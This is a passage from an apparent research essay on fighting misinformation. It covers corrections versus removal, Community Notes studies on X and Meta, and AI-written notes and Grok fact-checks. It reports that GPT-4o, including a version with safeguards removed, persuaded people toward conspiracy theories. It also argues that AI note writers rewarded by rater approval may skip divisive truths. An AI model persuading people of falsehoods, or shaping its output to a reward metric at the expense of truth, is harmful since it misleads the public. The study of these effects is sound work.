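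In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether talking with an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The 2,190 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to persuade them otherwise in a three-round conversation, while a control group talked with it about something else. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and rated over 99% of them true.

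*Just the Facts* (2025) tested what made the conversations work by varying the model's instructions. The effect survived most of the changes but disappeared when the model was told to argue without facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. So the persuasion seems to come from relevant evidence, not from special trust in machines or the model's politeness.

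The same ability can also strengthen false beliefs. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly the same. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. An AI corrector that has the facts wrong may therefore spread its mistake effectively, and the worried parent would have little chance of noticing.

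These conversations also don't seem to make people better, in any lasting way, at telling true from false. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no such improvement, although the conversations did lower belief in the misinformation they discussed. The parent could learn that measles kills and still believe the next false rumour about the vaccine.

This approach depends on people being willing to talk. Costello's participants had signed up for a study and spent several minutes explaining their views. A parent invited by a platform to discuss their post with a chatbot may just close the invitation.

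### What correction does to the person who posted

Most of these studies measure how corrections affect readers, but *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) measured how they affect the people being corrected. The researchers replied publicly and politely to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, with a link to a fact-checking website. Over the next 24 hours, the reliability of the news sources these users retweeted fell by roughly 1%, and their retweets became more partisan and more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves didn't detectably change.

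A 1% drop is small, but private messages about accuracy had the opposite effect in the same research group's earlier Twitter experiment. Privacy may not explain the difference, because the messages also differed in content. In the private ones, the researchers asked about a non-political headline and didn't accuse anyone of having posted something false. A fair test would be to send the same correction publicly to some users and privately to others.

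The tone of a correction seems to matter little to readers. The American Psychological Association's statement cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether they were rude, friendly or neutral, and whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user. Someone corrected in front of their own followers might care more about tone than a bystander does. The volunteer would probably be embarrassed and grateful. The man with the crime chart was arguing about politics and is much more like the people in Mosleh's experiment.

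Neither Twitter experiment tested whether posters took down or corrected the false post. Studies of community notes have looked at that.

### Correction compared with deletion

In the warehouse experiments, people who never saw the false claim do better than people who saw it with a correction, which favours removal. Porter and Wood's experiments favour rebuttal, because people who saw the claim with a correction do better than those who never saw it. The difference probably depends on whether the claim was new to people.

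But people in a control group don't know that anything has been hidden from them. On a platform, the author of a removed post usually finds out, and so do friends who notice that it has gone. They may show what psychologists call reactance, the tendency to want something more after losing the freedom to have it. In an experiment by Worchel and Arnold (1973), students who heard that someone had censored a speech became keener to hear it and moved towards the position they expected it to take.

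If the neighbourhood group reacted like that, deleting the measles post could strengthen the belief in the people who had seen it. That reaction is far from certain, because the experiment is over fifty years old and told every student about the censorship, whereas most users of a feed never learn that a particular post existed. To settle the question, researchers would need to delete a post for some people and correct it for others, tell both groups what had happened, and compare their beliefs and their trust in the platform, which none of the experiments described above does.

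### From the laboratory to the feed

Corrections probably look more effective in experiments than they are on platforms. Participants read a correction because it is part of the task. Outside experiments, few people seek out fact-checks on their own, as Altay and colleagues point out, and users may only glance at a note that appears on their screen. Asking participants to rate a claim's accuracy also makes them think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling.

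Researchers also measure belief more often than behaviour. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, argue that the field focuses too much on whether people find a claim accurate and too little on their attitudes and intentions. For example, a parent might accept that measles can kill and still put off vaccinating their child.

How many people read the note can change the cost rule's result. In the example with the early note, leaving the post up cost 49.5 and removing it cost 65, assuming the note halved the harm from every later view. If it halves the harm only for people who read it, and a third of later viewers do, leaving the post up costs 76.5, and the moderator should remove it. Rebuttal remains the better choice only if at least 62% of later viewers read the note.

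## What happens to posts that receive a Community Note

Studies of Community Notes on X measure what happened to real posts, including among users who scrolled past the note, so they avoid the main weakness of correction experiments. Outside researchers can do these studies because X publishes data on every note and rating. The studies find that users share a post much less once it has a note. But most proposed notes never appear on the post, and those that do usually appear after most of the sharing has happened.

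### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the bridging algorithm when X was still Twitter and Birdwatch was the programme's name. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm predicts each rating by adding four terms:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a general average, reflecting how readily raters call notes helpful.
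- i_u is the leniency of this particular rater.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness score.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which can be positive or negative. Their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm finds the set of numbers that best reproduces the ratings people have already given. It isn't given labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, but people who often disagree end up with opposite viewpoint scores. In the 2022 version, a note was published if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40 and rejected if the score was −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

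Suppose two people propose notes for the crime post. The first writes, "More scaremongering from people who can't read a chart. Murders fell." The second writes, "This chart covers one city. The official national count fell slightly." To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1 and a leniency of zero, and that μ is 0.2.

| Note | "Helpful" from the +1 side | "Helpful" from the −1 side | Overall | Note's viewpoint | Helpfulness score |
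|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaremongering | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One city | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores in the last column reproduce the ratings. For the first note, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 gives 1 on the friendly side, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 gives 0 on the other side. For the second, 0.2 + 0.5 gives 0.7 on both sides. The first note is more popular, but only the second note's score, 0.5, passes 0.40.

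Suppose the four opponents never rated the first note, so all 16 of its ratings are "helpful". Those ratings are 0.8 above the general average. The note might be excellent or its raters might share its viewpoint, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. Wojcik and colleagues deal with this by penalising large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores. The best fit then attributes only about a sixth of the 0.8 to helpfulness, so the note scores roughly 0.13 and stays hidden. It would have passed Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful".

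The basic threshold doesn't seem to have changed. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* still gives it as 0.4 when describing research on posts from early 2025. But a score of 0.4 is no longer always enough. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes an extra filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if dozens of people have rated them and most approved. X also began testing a new way of combining ratings in November 2025, after critics complained that notes were too slow, according to *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025).

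The score measures agreement rather than truth, but the notes it selects do seem to inform people. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim. The researchers found no significant effect on whether users considered the post "accurate". They suspect that some readers accept that a claim is wrong but feel that the post expresses a larger truth. A reader of the crime post, for example, could accept that murders fell and still think the man was right about crime.

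### Sharing after a note appears

Twitter tested how notes affect sharing by randomly showing them to some users and hiding them from others. Users who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. Random assignment makes this good evidence, although the company was testing its own product.

Outside researchers can't hide notes from people, so they have to estimate how a post would have spread without one. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, by Slaughter and colleagues, followed 40,078 posts and used synthetic controls to make this estimate. Each post with a note was compared with a mix of posts without notes, weighted to match its spread up to the moment the note appeared. The estimated effect is the difference in spread after that moment. Between March and June 2023, notes reduced later reposts by 46.1% and likes by 44.1%.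 Views fell by a smaller percentage, which matters because the cost rule counts harm per view.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample and a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change. Suppose reposts of a post without a note fall from 100 to 50 an hour as people lose interest, while reposts of a similar post fall from 100 to 20 after it gets a note. The note's estimated effect is the difference between 50 and 20, a 60% reduction.

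The sample covered 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024, all with at least a proposed note. The researchers matched posts that had published notes with similar posts that didn't. Published notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average. The reduction was 36.3% in the first hour and reached 67.4% by the twelfth.

The gap between 46.1% and 61.2% is mostly due to the different dates the studies cover. For the four months that overlap with Slaughter's study, Chuai and colleagues' estimates range from 45.6% to 55.2%, and their estimates grew as the programme developed. This close agreement between two different methods is reassuring, but both could overstate the effect of notes. If a newspaper debunks a claim, its article may lead raters to approve the note and users to stop sharing the post, and the estimates would then include the article's effect. Chuai and colleagues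 found no meaningful difference in trends during the hours before notes appeared, which makes this less likely to explain much of the effect.

Notes worked about equally well on left-leaning and right-leaning users. They had less effect on people who had interacted with the author before (58.6%) than on people who hadn't (68.2%). They were also less effective on health posts, political posts, and posts from accounts with many followers. So the average probably overstates the effect a note would have on the measles post or the crime post, especially among the author's friends.

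X's recommendation algorithm doesn't demote posts for having a note, so Chuai and colleagues attribute the decline to users' own choices. This makes Community Notes a fair test of rebuttal.

### Why the overall effect is much smaller

Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note cuts a post's reposts by 61.2% after it appears, but cuts total reposts by only 14.9%. Half of the reposts that a post with a note received in its first 36 hours came within about six hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear.

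Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 760 of them happen before the note arrives. The note can affect only the remaining 240. If it prevents 61.2% of those, it prevents about 147 reposts, or just under 15% of the total.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which every note appeared two hours after its post, and total reposts fell by 52.3%. Notes that appeared more than 24 hours after the post made no statistically significant difference to total reposts.

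These results suggest that the late-note example for the cost rule, with 80% of views before the note, was more realistic than the early-note one. If views follow the same pattern as reposts, about 24% come after the note. With the same invented costs as before, leaving the post up then costs 79.2 and removing it costs 65. The rule assumed that a note halves the harm per view but doesn't reduce the number of views. If it also reduces later views by a fifth, leaving the post up still costs about 77.

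The 14.9% also applies only to posts that eventually got a note. In Chuai's data, 36,082 of the 237,180 posts did, or about 15%. If posts with and without published notes spread equally widely, notes prevented only about 2% of the reposts of all the posts that somebody had tried to correct. Some of those posts didn't need correcting, since people also propose bad notes, but 2% is probably closer than 61% to the programme's effect on misinformation as a whole.

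This may also explain a result that looks contradictory. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) says that the same research group found elsewhere that notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Chuai and colleagues cite an analysis of total engagement before and shortly after the programme's launch, and say that their own estimate of the overall effect was also smaller in that early period. A note can greatly reduce sharing of one post without visibly changing the total.

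### Delays and missing notes

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analysed all 1.76 million notes submitted from January 2021 to March 2025. More than 90% were never published. The share published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025 for English notes, but rose from 3.6% to 7.1% for Spanish notes. By early 2025, 17% of the English notes had received no ratings.

The number of people writing notes more than doubled in 2024, according to DDIA, but de la Fuente and colleagues found that the number rating them had hardly changed in two years, which would explain the backlog.

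Newer figures are somewhat better. Purnell found that 8.9% of human-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026 were published, and that AI-written notes were published at about twice that rate. Among the human-written notes that received a final verdict, 68.5% were published. Together, these percentages imply that only about 13% of human-written notes received a verdict. Notes therefore usually fail because too few people rated them or because their support was too one-sided, rather than because raters agreed they were bad.

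Estimates of the delay differ partly because researchers start the clock at different times:

| Source | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell | Writing of the note to a verdict, human-written notes | 6.3 hours (median) |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Post to published note, March 2024 to March 2025 | 15.6 hours (median) |
| Chuai and colleagues | Post to published note, October 2022 to June 2024 | 18.1 hours (median), 62.9 hours (mean) |
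| DDIA | Submission of the note to publication "in a definite way", 2025 | 14 days (mean) |

A few very late notes can pull a mean far above the median. DDIA's figure is so much higher than the others that it may measure the time until a note's status stopped changing, rather than the time until readers first saw the note.

Even the shortest of these delays would be too long for the polling post. If the volunteer posts the wrong closing time at 3 p.m. and the polls close at 8 p.m., a note has five hours to appear. In Chuai's sample, the earliest note took over an hour and only 5.2% appeared within four hours. Ordinary replies are far quicker. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an analysis of over 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts had a debunking reply within two hours, while a note took 24 hours on average. But a reply isn't shown to everyone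 who sees the post, and short corrections from other users had small effects in experiments.

Notes do worst in emergencies, when many false claims appear at once. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total. Only 10% had a published note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. Half of the remaining posts had at least one proposed note that never got enough support to be published. In a similar sample of posts about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% had a note.

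The 46-hour figure is rough because it is based on only five posts (10 per cent of 50). The researchers also picked posts that were already popular, but popular false claims are the ones most likely to hurt people in an emergency. The hurricane rumours encouraged some people to refuse help from relief agencies and ignore their orders.

### Authors who delete their posts

Sometimes a note persuades the author to delete the post. This matters for sincere errors because the author chooses to remove it, so the platform doesn't have to.

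In *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, Gao, Zhang and Rui (2026) measured whether public notes lead users to delete their posts. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A note that scores 0.41 is about as good as one that scores 0.39, but only the first is visible to the public. If users delete many more of the posts whose notes scored just above the cutoff, the likely reason is the public note.

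The researchers analysed 264,600 posts from the summer of 2024 and from January and February 2025. According to the University of Rochester, where Rui works, users were 32% more likely to delete a post of theirs if it had a public note than if only contributors could see the note. They also deleted posts sooner when the note appeared sooner, and verified users were particularly quick to do so.

Chuai and colleagues used the same cutoff and found that a published note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the increase in likelihood is smaller than 94.3%. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts without a note, the odds are 1 to 9, and raising them by 94.3% brings the share to about 18%. The other study's 32% increase in likelihood would bring it to about 13%. The two estimates therefore differ, but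 by less than a direct comparison of 94.3% and 32% would suggest. Both concern notes that barely passed or barely failed, and a note with overwhelming support might prompt more deletions.

Gao and colleagues conclude that people delete noted posts mainly because they worry about their reputation and feel social pressure. So a deletion doesn't prove that the poster was sincere or that the note changed their mind. The volunteer who posted the wrong closing time would delete it to protect voters, but a liar might delete the same post to protect their reputation. The parent who still believes that measles cannot kill may leave the post up no matter how many notes it gets.

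Rui argues that, in the long run, it is better for authors to delete misleading posts themselves than for platforms to remove them. That seems right for the author, who keeps control and gets an explanation. For readers, deletion has some of the same drawbacks as removal by the platform, because the note disappears with the post. Ideally, the volunteer would also post the right time.

Deleting one post doesn't seem to make users more careful. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after each note, with users whose posts had only unpublished notes as the comparison group. They found no significant change in how many original posts users wrote, or in how many of those a GPT model classified as misleading. After an account's first note,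 posting changed by an estimated −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%).

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material wrote 10.2% more posts after receiving their first note. They may also have written about 8% more misleading posts, though the evidence for that is weaker. Perhaps these users wanted to answer their critics, although Mosleh's Twitter experiment with public corrections found no detectable change in the posts people wrote themselves.

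About 64% of the accounts with a published note had only one in the whole dataset, but the other 36% accounted for 76% of the cases. A note is a reasonable way to handle an author who slips once, as the volunteer did. For authors who get notes repeatedly, it limits the damage from each post but doesn't reduce the number of misleading posts they write, whether or not they believe them.

### Accuracy and the topics that fail

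Published notes seem to be mostly accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes on vaccine misinformation were accurate. They also reviewed the 50 notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Most used neutral language, and more than three-quarters were easy to understand and addressed the post's claim, but only 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. Dozens of published notes elsewhere in the data linked to Kremlin-affiliated propaganda sites.

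Accurate notes that never appear are a more serious problem. The researchers reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that had attracted the most votes. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two were published. The posts left without a note included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Three people made these judgments about a small sample, and a Republican rater might have judged some of the notes differently. But the result is to be expected from the algorithm's design, because many Republicans believe the election was stolen and a note that says otherwise will look one-sided.

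About half of the roughly 27,000 published notes in the study concerned soft news, such as celebrities and lifestyle. Politics and conflict made up 22%, health 8%, and disasters and breaking events 3%. Notes about conspiracy theories mostly dealt with fringe beliefs that people from both parties can agree are false, such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing. Notes less often addressed election denial or the Great Replacement, a racist theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants.

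The outcome for the crime post may depend on the note's wording. Raters on both sides could support "This chart covers one city", but probably not a note about whether the government is soft on crime. Raters should agree easily on a note correcting the closing time, but not soon enough. The measles note probably falls in between, depending on how closely raters' views of vaccines follow their politics.

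A note can also disappear after it is published. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event" and asked followers to vote down the note on the post. Within an hour, the note received a surge of "not helpful" ratings and disappeared. Another user, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals during 2024, and half of those posts no longer show a note. De la Fuente and colleagues can't tell whether the appeals caused each removal. X has safeguards against coordinated voting, and the researchers found no strong evidence of successful foreign manipulation.

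### Meta's notes before the midterms

Meta built its notes on X's open-source algorithm, and the programme started slowly. In September 2025, about five months after launch, a Meta executive said that contributors had written more than 15,000 notes and that 6% had been published, which is about 900.

The programme was much larger by the US midterm elections of November 2026. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. A Meta spokesperson said the average was 240 a day, slightly more than he found, so his collection is probably close to complete. He used a small Claude model to identify the notes about American politics, and in a sample he checked, he agreed with 90% of its classifications.

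About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, were political. Some, though relatively few, debunked claims by politicians, which Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to do. This is an advantage of notes, since a politician's sincere error can reach far more voters than a neighbour's.

Mantzarlis also found that many notes gave opinions or added unnecessary context instead of checking facts. This weakens Meta's argument that notes outnumber the fact-checks they replaced, because an opinion about a candidate doesn't correct anything. It also shows a limit of the helpfulness score, since raters with different views can all like a note that contains no correction.

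Nobody outside Meta can say how much its notes reduce sharing. The Oversight Board reported in March 2026 that Meta had promised to publish data "on par" with X's. Meta still publishes only a page of about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, and Mantzarlis found the other published notes through the data feed behind that page. The feed leaves out notes that were never published, and Chuai and colleagues needed notes of that kind for their comparison group on X.

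## What happens when AI writes the rebuttals

AI can draft community notes quickly and in huge numbers. If that made rebuttal fast and common enough, a moderator could leave up some false posts that now seem to need removal. X has been trying AI-written notes since September 2025. AI writers have greatly increased the supply of published notes but have done much less to reduce the delay.

### How X admits and rewards AI writers

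Outside developers can connect AI writers to Community Notes on X, but people still decide which notes appear. X labels the AI-written notes for raters and scores them with the same bridging algorithm as human notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are reporting on their own product, though the notes and ratings are public.

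A new AI writer must first pass three checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must flag no more than 2% as harassment or abuse. For the third check, another model uses past ratings to predict whether the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion.

After that, X sets each AI writer's daily quota from its hit rate, which is the number of published notes minus the number rejected, divided by all its recent notes. Suppose a writer's last 100 notes include 15 that X published, 5 that raters rejected and 80 with no verdict. The hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows 500. Human notes with enough ratings to count have a hit rate of about 1.4%, which would allow an AI writer roughly five notes a day.

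X also controls which posts the AI writers see. It sorts posts into four queues by how many users have asked for a note or otherwise questioned the post. The smallest queue receives about 430 posts a day, with a median age on arrival of about ten hours. The largest queue, which includes posts that only one user has questioned, receives about 24,000 a day. Their median age is about three hours, and a tenth are nine minutes old or less. New writers get only the smallest queue, so they start with the oldest posts.

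### The largest writer, step by step

SpaceXAI runs the largest AI writer itself, under the same quotas as everyone else. Suppose the crime post spreads widely and somebody asks Grok, X's chatbot, whether it is true. That question can put the post in the largest queue, and the writer then goes through these steps:

1. **Choosing.** A model estimates whether the post will ever get a published note, using its text, its likes and views, and the author's history with notes.
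2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then draft notes or decline. One of them has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
3. **Checking.** Other models reject drafts that raters probably won't like, drafts that repeat recent mistakes, and drafts whose sources don't match the post's pictures or video.
4. **Revising.** If the note has no verdict after one hour, and again after three, the writer tries to produce a better version.
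5. **Deleting.** Once three ratings are in, another model checks for new ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail.

In four weeks of June 2026, 682,889 posts entered the largest queue. The writer kept 116,649 of them after the first step, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. X published notes on 946, about one in 720 of the posts that entered.

The AI writer is selective partly because a note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear, so it skips posts that too few people are likely to see. Unlike a viral crime chart, a measles post with forty readers has almost no chance of getting a note.

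### Whether raters prefer AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered the evidence, and an OpenAI model decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the system's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

X published 13.07% of the AI's notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but the gap may partly reflect timing. The AI could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a late note can go unpublished even if everyone who sees it likes it.

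Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings instead of final verdicts, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. AI notes averaged higher among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. Second, they recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged each note. The AI notes again scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have passed the threshold was not statistically significant.

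AI notes have a real advantage, but its size depends on the rater's politics. When Li and Bakker modelled the three groups of raters separately, AI notes gained about 0.10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Since a note needs support from both sides, better ratings from one side won't always get it published. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest.

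Raters more often praised the AI notes for their sources and neutral language, but they also more often said that a note wasn't needed, frequently because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. For example, it might correct the satirist who called measles "just a spicy freckle".

Purnell found a much larger advantage for AI notes across 423,915 notes. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

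Those figures exaggerate the difference in quality, because the AI and human notes were mostly about different posts. AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned, and the quota penalizes them for poor choices. In about 18% of the human notes, the writer argues that the post is *not* misleading. *Fact-check?* explains that X never displays such notes, however well people rate them. Excluding them raises the human publication rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%. Li and Bakker's comparison of AI and human notes on the same posts is a better guide to quality, and it suggests that AI notes are only somewhat better on average.

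Combining AI drafts with human feedback has worked badly so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after contributors rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Revisions improved the notes' scores, especially when a contributor had challenged the draft's main claim. But only 1.8% of the collaborative notes became public, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone.

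The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Only about 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each improved version had to persuade mostly new raters. The comparison isn't entirely fair to collaborative notes, because 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other kind of note and may have been harder or less visible.

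### How much AI has added

By June 2026, SpaceXAI's writer was producing 52% of all published notes, according to Miller and colleagues. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. The daily number of published notes, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026.

Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work, which is mostly right, but their figures imply some replacement. For every 100 notes a day X published before the AI writers arrived, it now publishes 186. If SpaceXAI's writer still produces 52% of them, everyone else produces about 89, and some of those come from other AI writers. So people probably get fewer notes published than before. They haven't necessarily stopped writing, since Purnell found a fairly steady number of human notes up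 to March. Perhaps an AI note now often appears first, and nobody sees a reason to add another.

Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts wrote just over half of all visible community notes, and attributed this to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant accounts. Although raters can still reject anything these accounts write, they can't approve a note that nobody drafted, so X's choices about which posts deserve an answer now affect half of the published notes.

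Human raters do catch mistakes by AI note writers. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI-written notes that seemed to be based on information from before Donald Trump's second term, and raters kept them off the posts. Raters had less control over another AI draft, which looked like a sincere correction but wrongly claimed that a video of a Boston protest from that month dated from 2017. They never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread the false claim for a few hours, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated it in a post he later deleted.

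### Fast drafts, slow ratings

A faster draft helps readers only if ratings follow quickly. On posts where SpaceXAI's writer and somebody else both proposed notes, the SpaceXAI note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. But Purnell found that the median wait for a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that was not statistically significant.

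Even if an AI drafted a note the moment a post appeared, readers would typically wait six hours to see it, and about half of the early reposts would have happened by then. Based on Chuai and colleagues' figures, a note shown at that point would cut total reposts by about 31%, roughly double the reduction they measured.

The cost rule shows how well this can replace removal. In the middle example, with harm of 0.001 per view, removing the post costs 65. If a note appears after half of the views and halves the harm from each later view, leaving the post up costs 67.5. If the note also reduces the number of later views by a fifth, the cost falls to 63, slightly less than that of removal.

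But that assumes X publishes a note. If it doesn't, the harm from leaving the post up is 90. So the moderator would need to be about 93% sure that a note will be published before choosing to wait, and X publishes only 18% of AI notes. Some posts attract several attempts, which raises their chances above 18%, but still far below 93%. For posts like this one, the low chance of publication is now a bigger obstacle than the delay.

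More raters would help with both. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Purnell found 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings and estimated that X would publish 6,193 of them if enough people rated them. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the notes people ignored are as good as those they rated.

None of this is enough for the polling post. Only 12.7% of the AI notes that got a verdict got it within two hours, and a post about one polling station might not attract ten raters all day.

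### Truths that divide raters

An AI writer whose success depends on pleasing raters has an incentive to avoid unpopular truths. An accurate note on a post claiming the 2020 election was stolen would probably divide raters and end without a verdict, which would lower the writer's hit rate and its quota. Correcting a fake celebrity photograph would be much less risky.

SpaceXAI's pipeline has the same bias at nearly every step. One model drops posts that seem unlikely to get a published note, another rejects drafts that raters probably won't like, and the deletion model looks at how ratings divide by viewpoint. These models can leave a false claim unanswered without being wrong about the facts, if they correctly predict that raters will disagree.

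Some evidence counts against this worry. Purnell found that X published 15.8% of AI notes on politics and only 5.7% of human ones, with a smaller advantage for AI notes on war and conflict. Careful wording may explain part of the gap. An AI that writes "This chart covers one city" instead of "More scaremongering" makes the truth easier to accept without changing it. But the numbers would look the same if AI writers had picked easier political posts.

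Miller and colleagues' evaluation can't separate these explanations, because it judges the choice of posts by whether other writers' notes on them became public. It doesn't count the loss of a true note that raters would never agree on. A better test would have professional fact-checkers choose a set of false claims, including divisive ones, and measure how many the writer skips, drafts and deletes. Until somebody runs that test, a moderator shouldn't treat the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate.

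### Chatbots that answer under the post

Chatbots answer without waiting for ratings. A user on X can reply to the crime post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer. In *Fact-check?*, which covers queries from January and February 2026, the median answer came after 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a visible note, and for those posts the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question.

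Grok replies quickly to the person asking, but most readers of the original post never see the reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, soon after X introduced the feature. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. People who wanted to verify something also asked late, typically about six hours after the post.

X could show the answer to everyone directly under the post. That would solve the problem of reach but remove the human check that stopped the mistaken notes about Trump. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how accurate the answers are.

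*@Grok Is This True?* compared the two chatbots that people use this way on X with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* cites an updated comparison on 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. So on the posts that users question, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker about as often as another professional did. X has since moved to newer versions of Grok, so these figures may understate its current accuracy.

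Average accuracy can hide failures on breaking news, where sources are scarce and a wrong answer may do the most damage. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined the first days of the war, and Chopra's *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported that Grok had given inaccurate and contradictory answers. Full Fact also found chatbots repeating false claims about wars and AI-generated images, though Google objected that the test had used outdated models. Indicator takes the sensible position that Grok may be right more often than wrong overall, but that nobody should rely on a single answer about fast-moving news.

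Readers can't easily check the answers either. Only 30.4% of Grok's replies in *Fact-check?* linked to or named a source. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that chatbot fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones. However, when participants knew the answer came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

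Unlike community notes, chatbots can confirm that a post is true. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% as true. If a neighbour doubts a nurse's accurate post about measles, Grok can confirm the post, while a community note confirming it would stay hidden.

Chatbots may also be drawing people away from the notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that projected Community Notes activity if Grok had never launched on X. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else may explain the difference, but if readers are asking Grok instead of rating notes, they are worsening the shortage of raters.

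## What happens when platforms remove false posts

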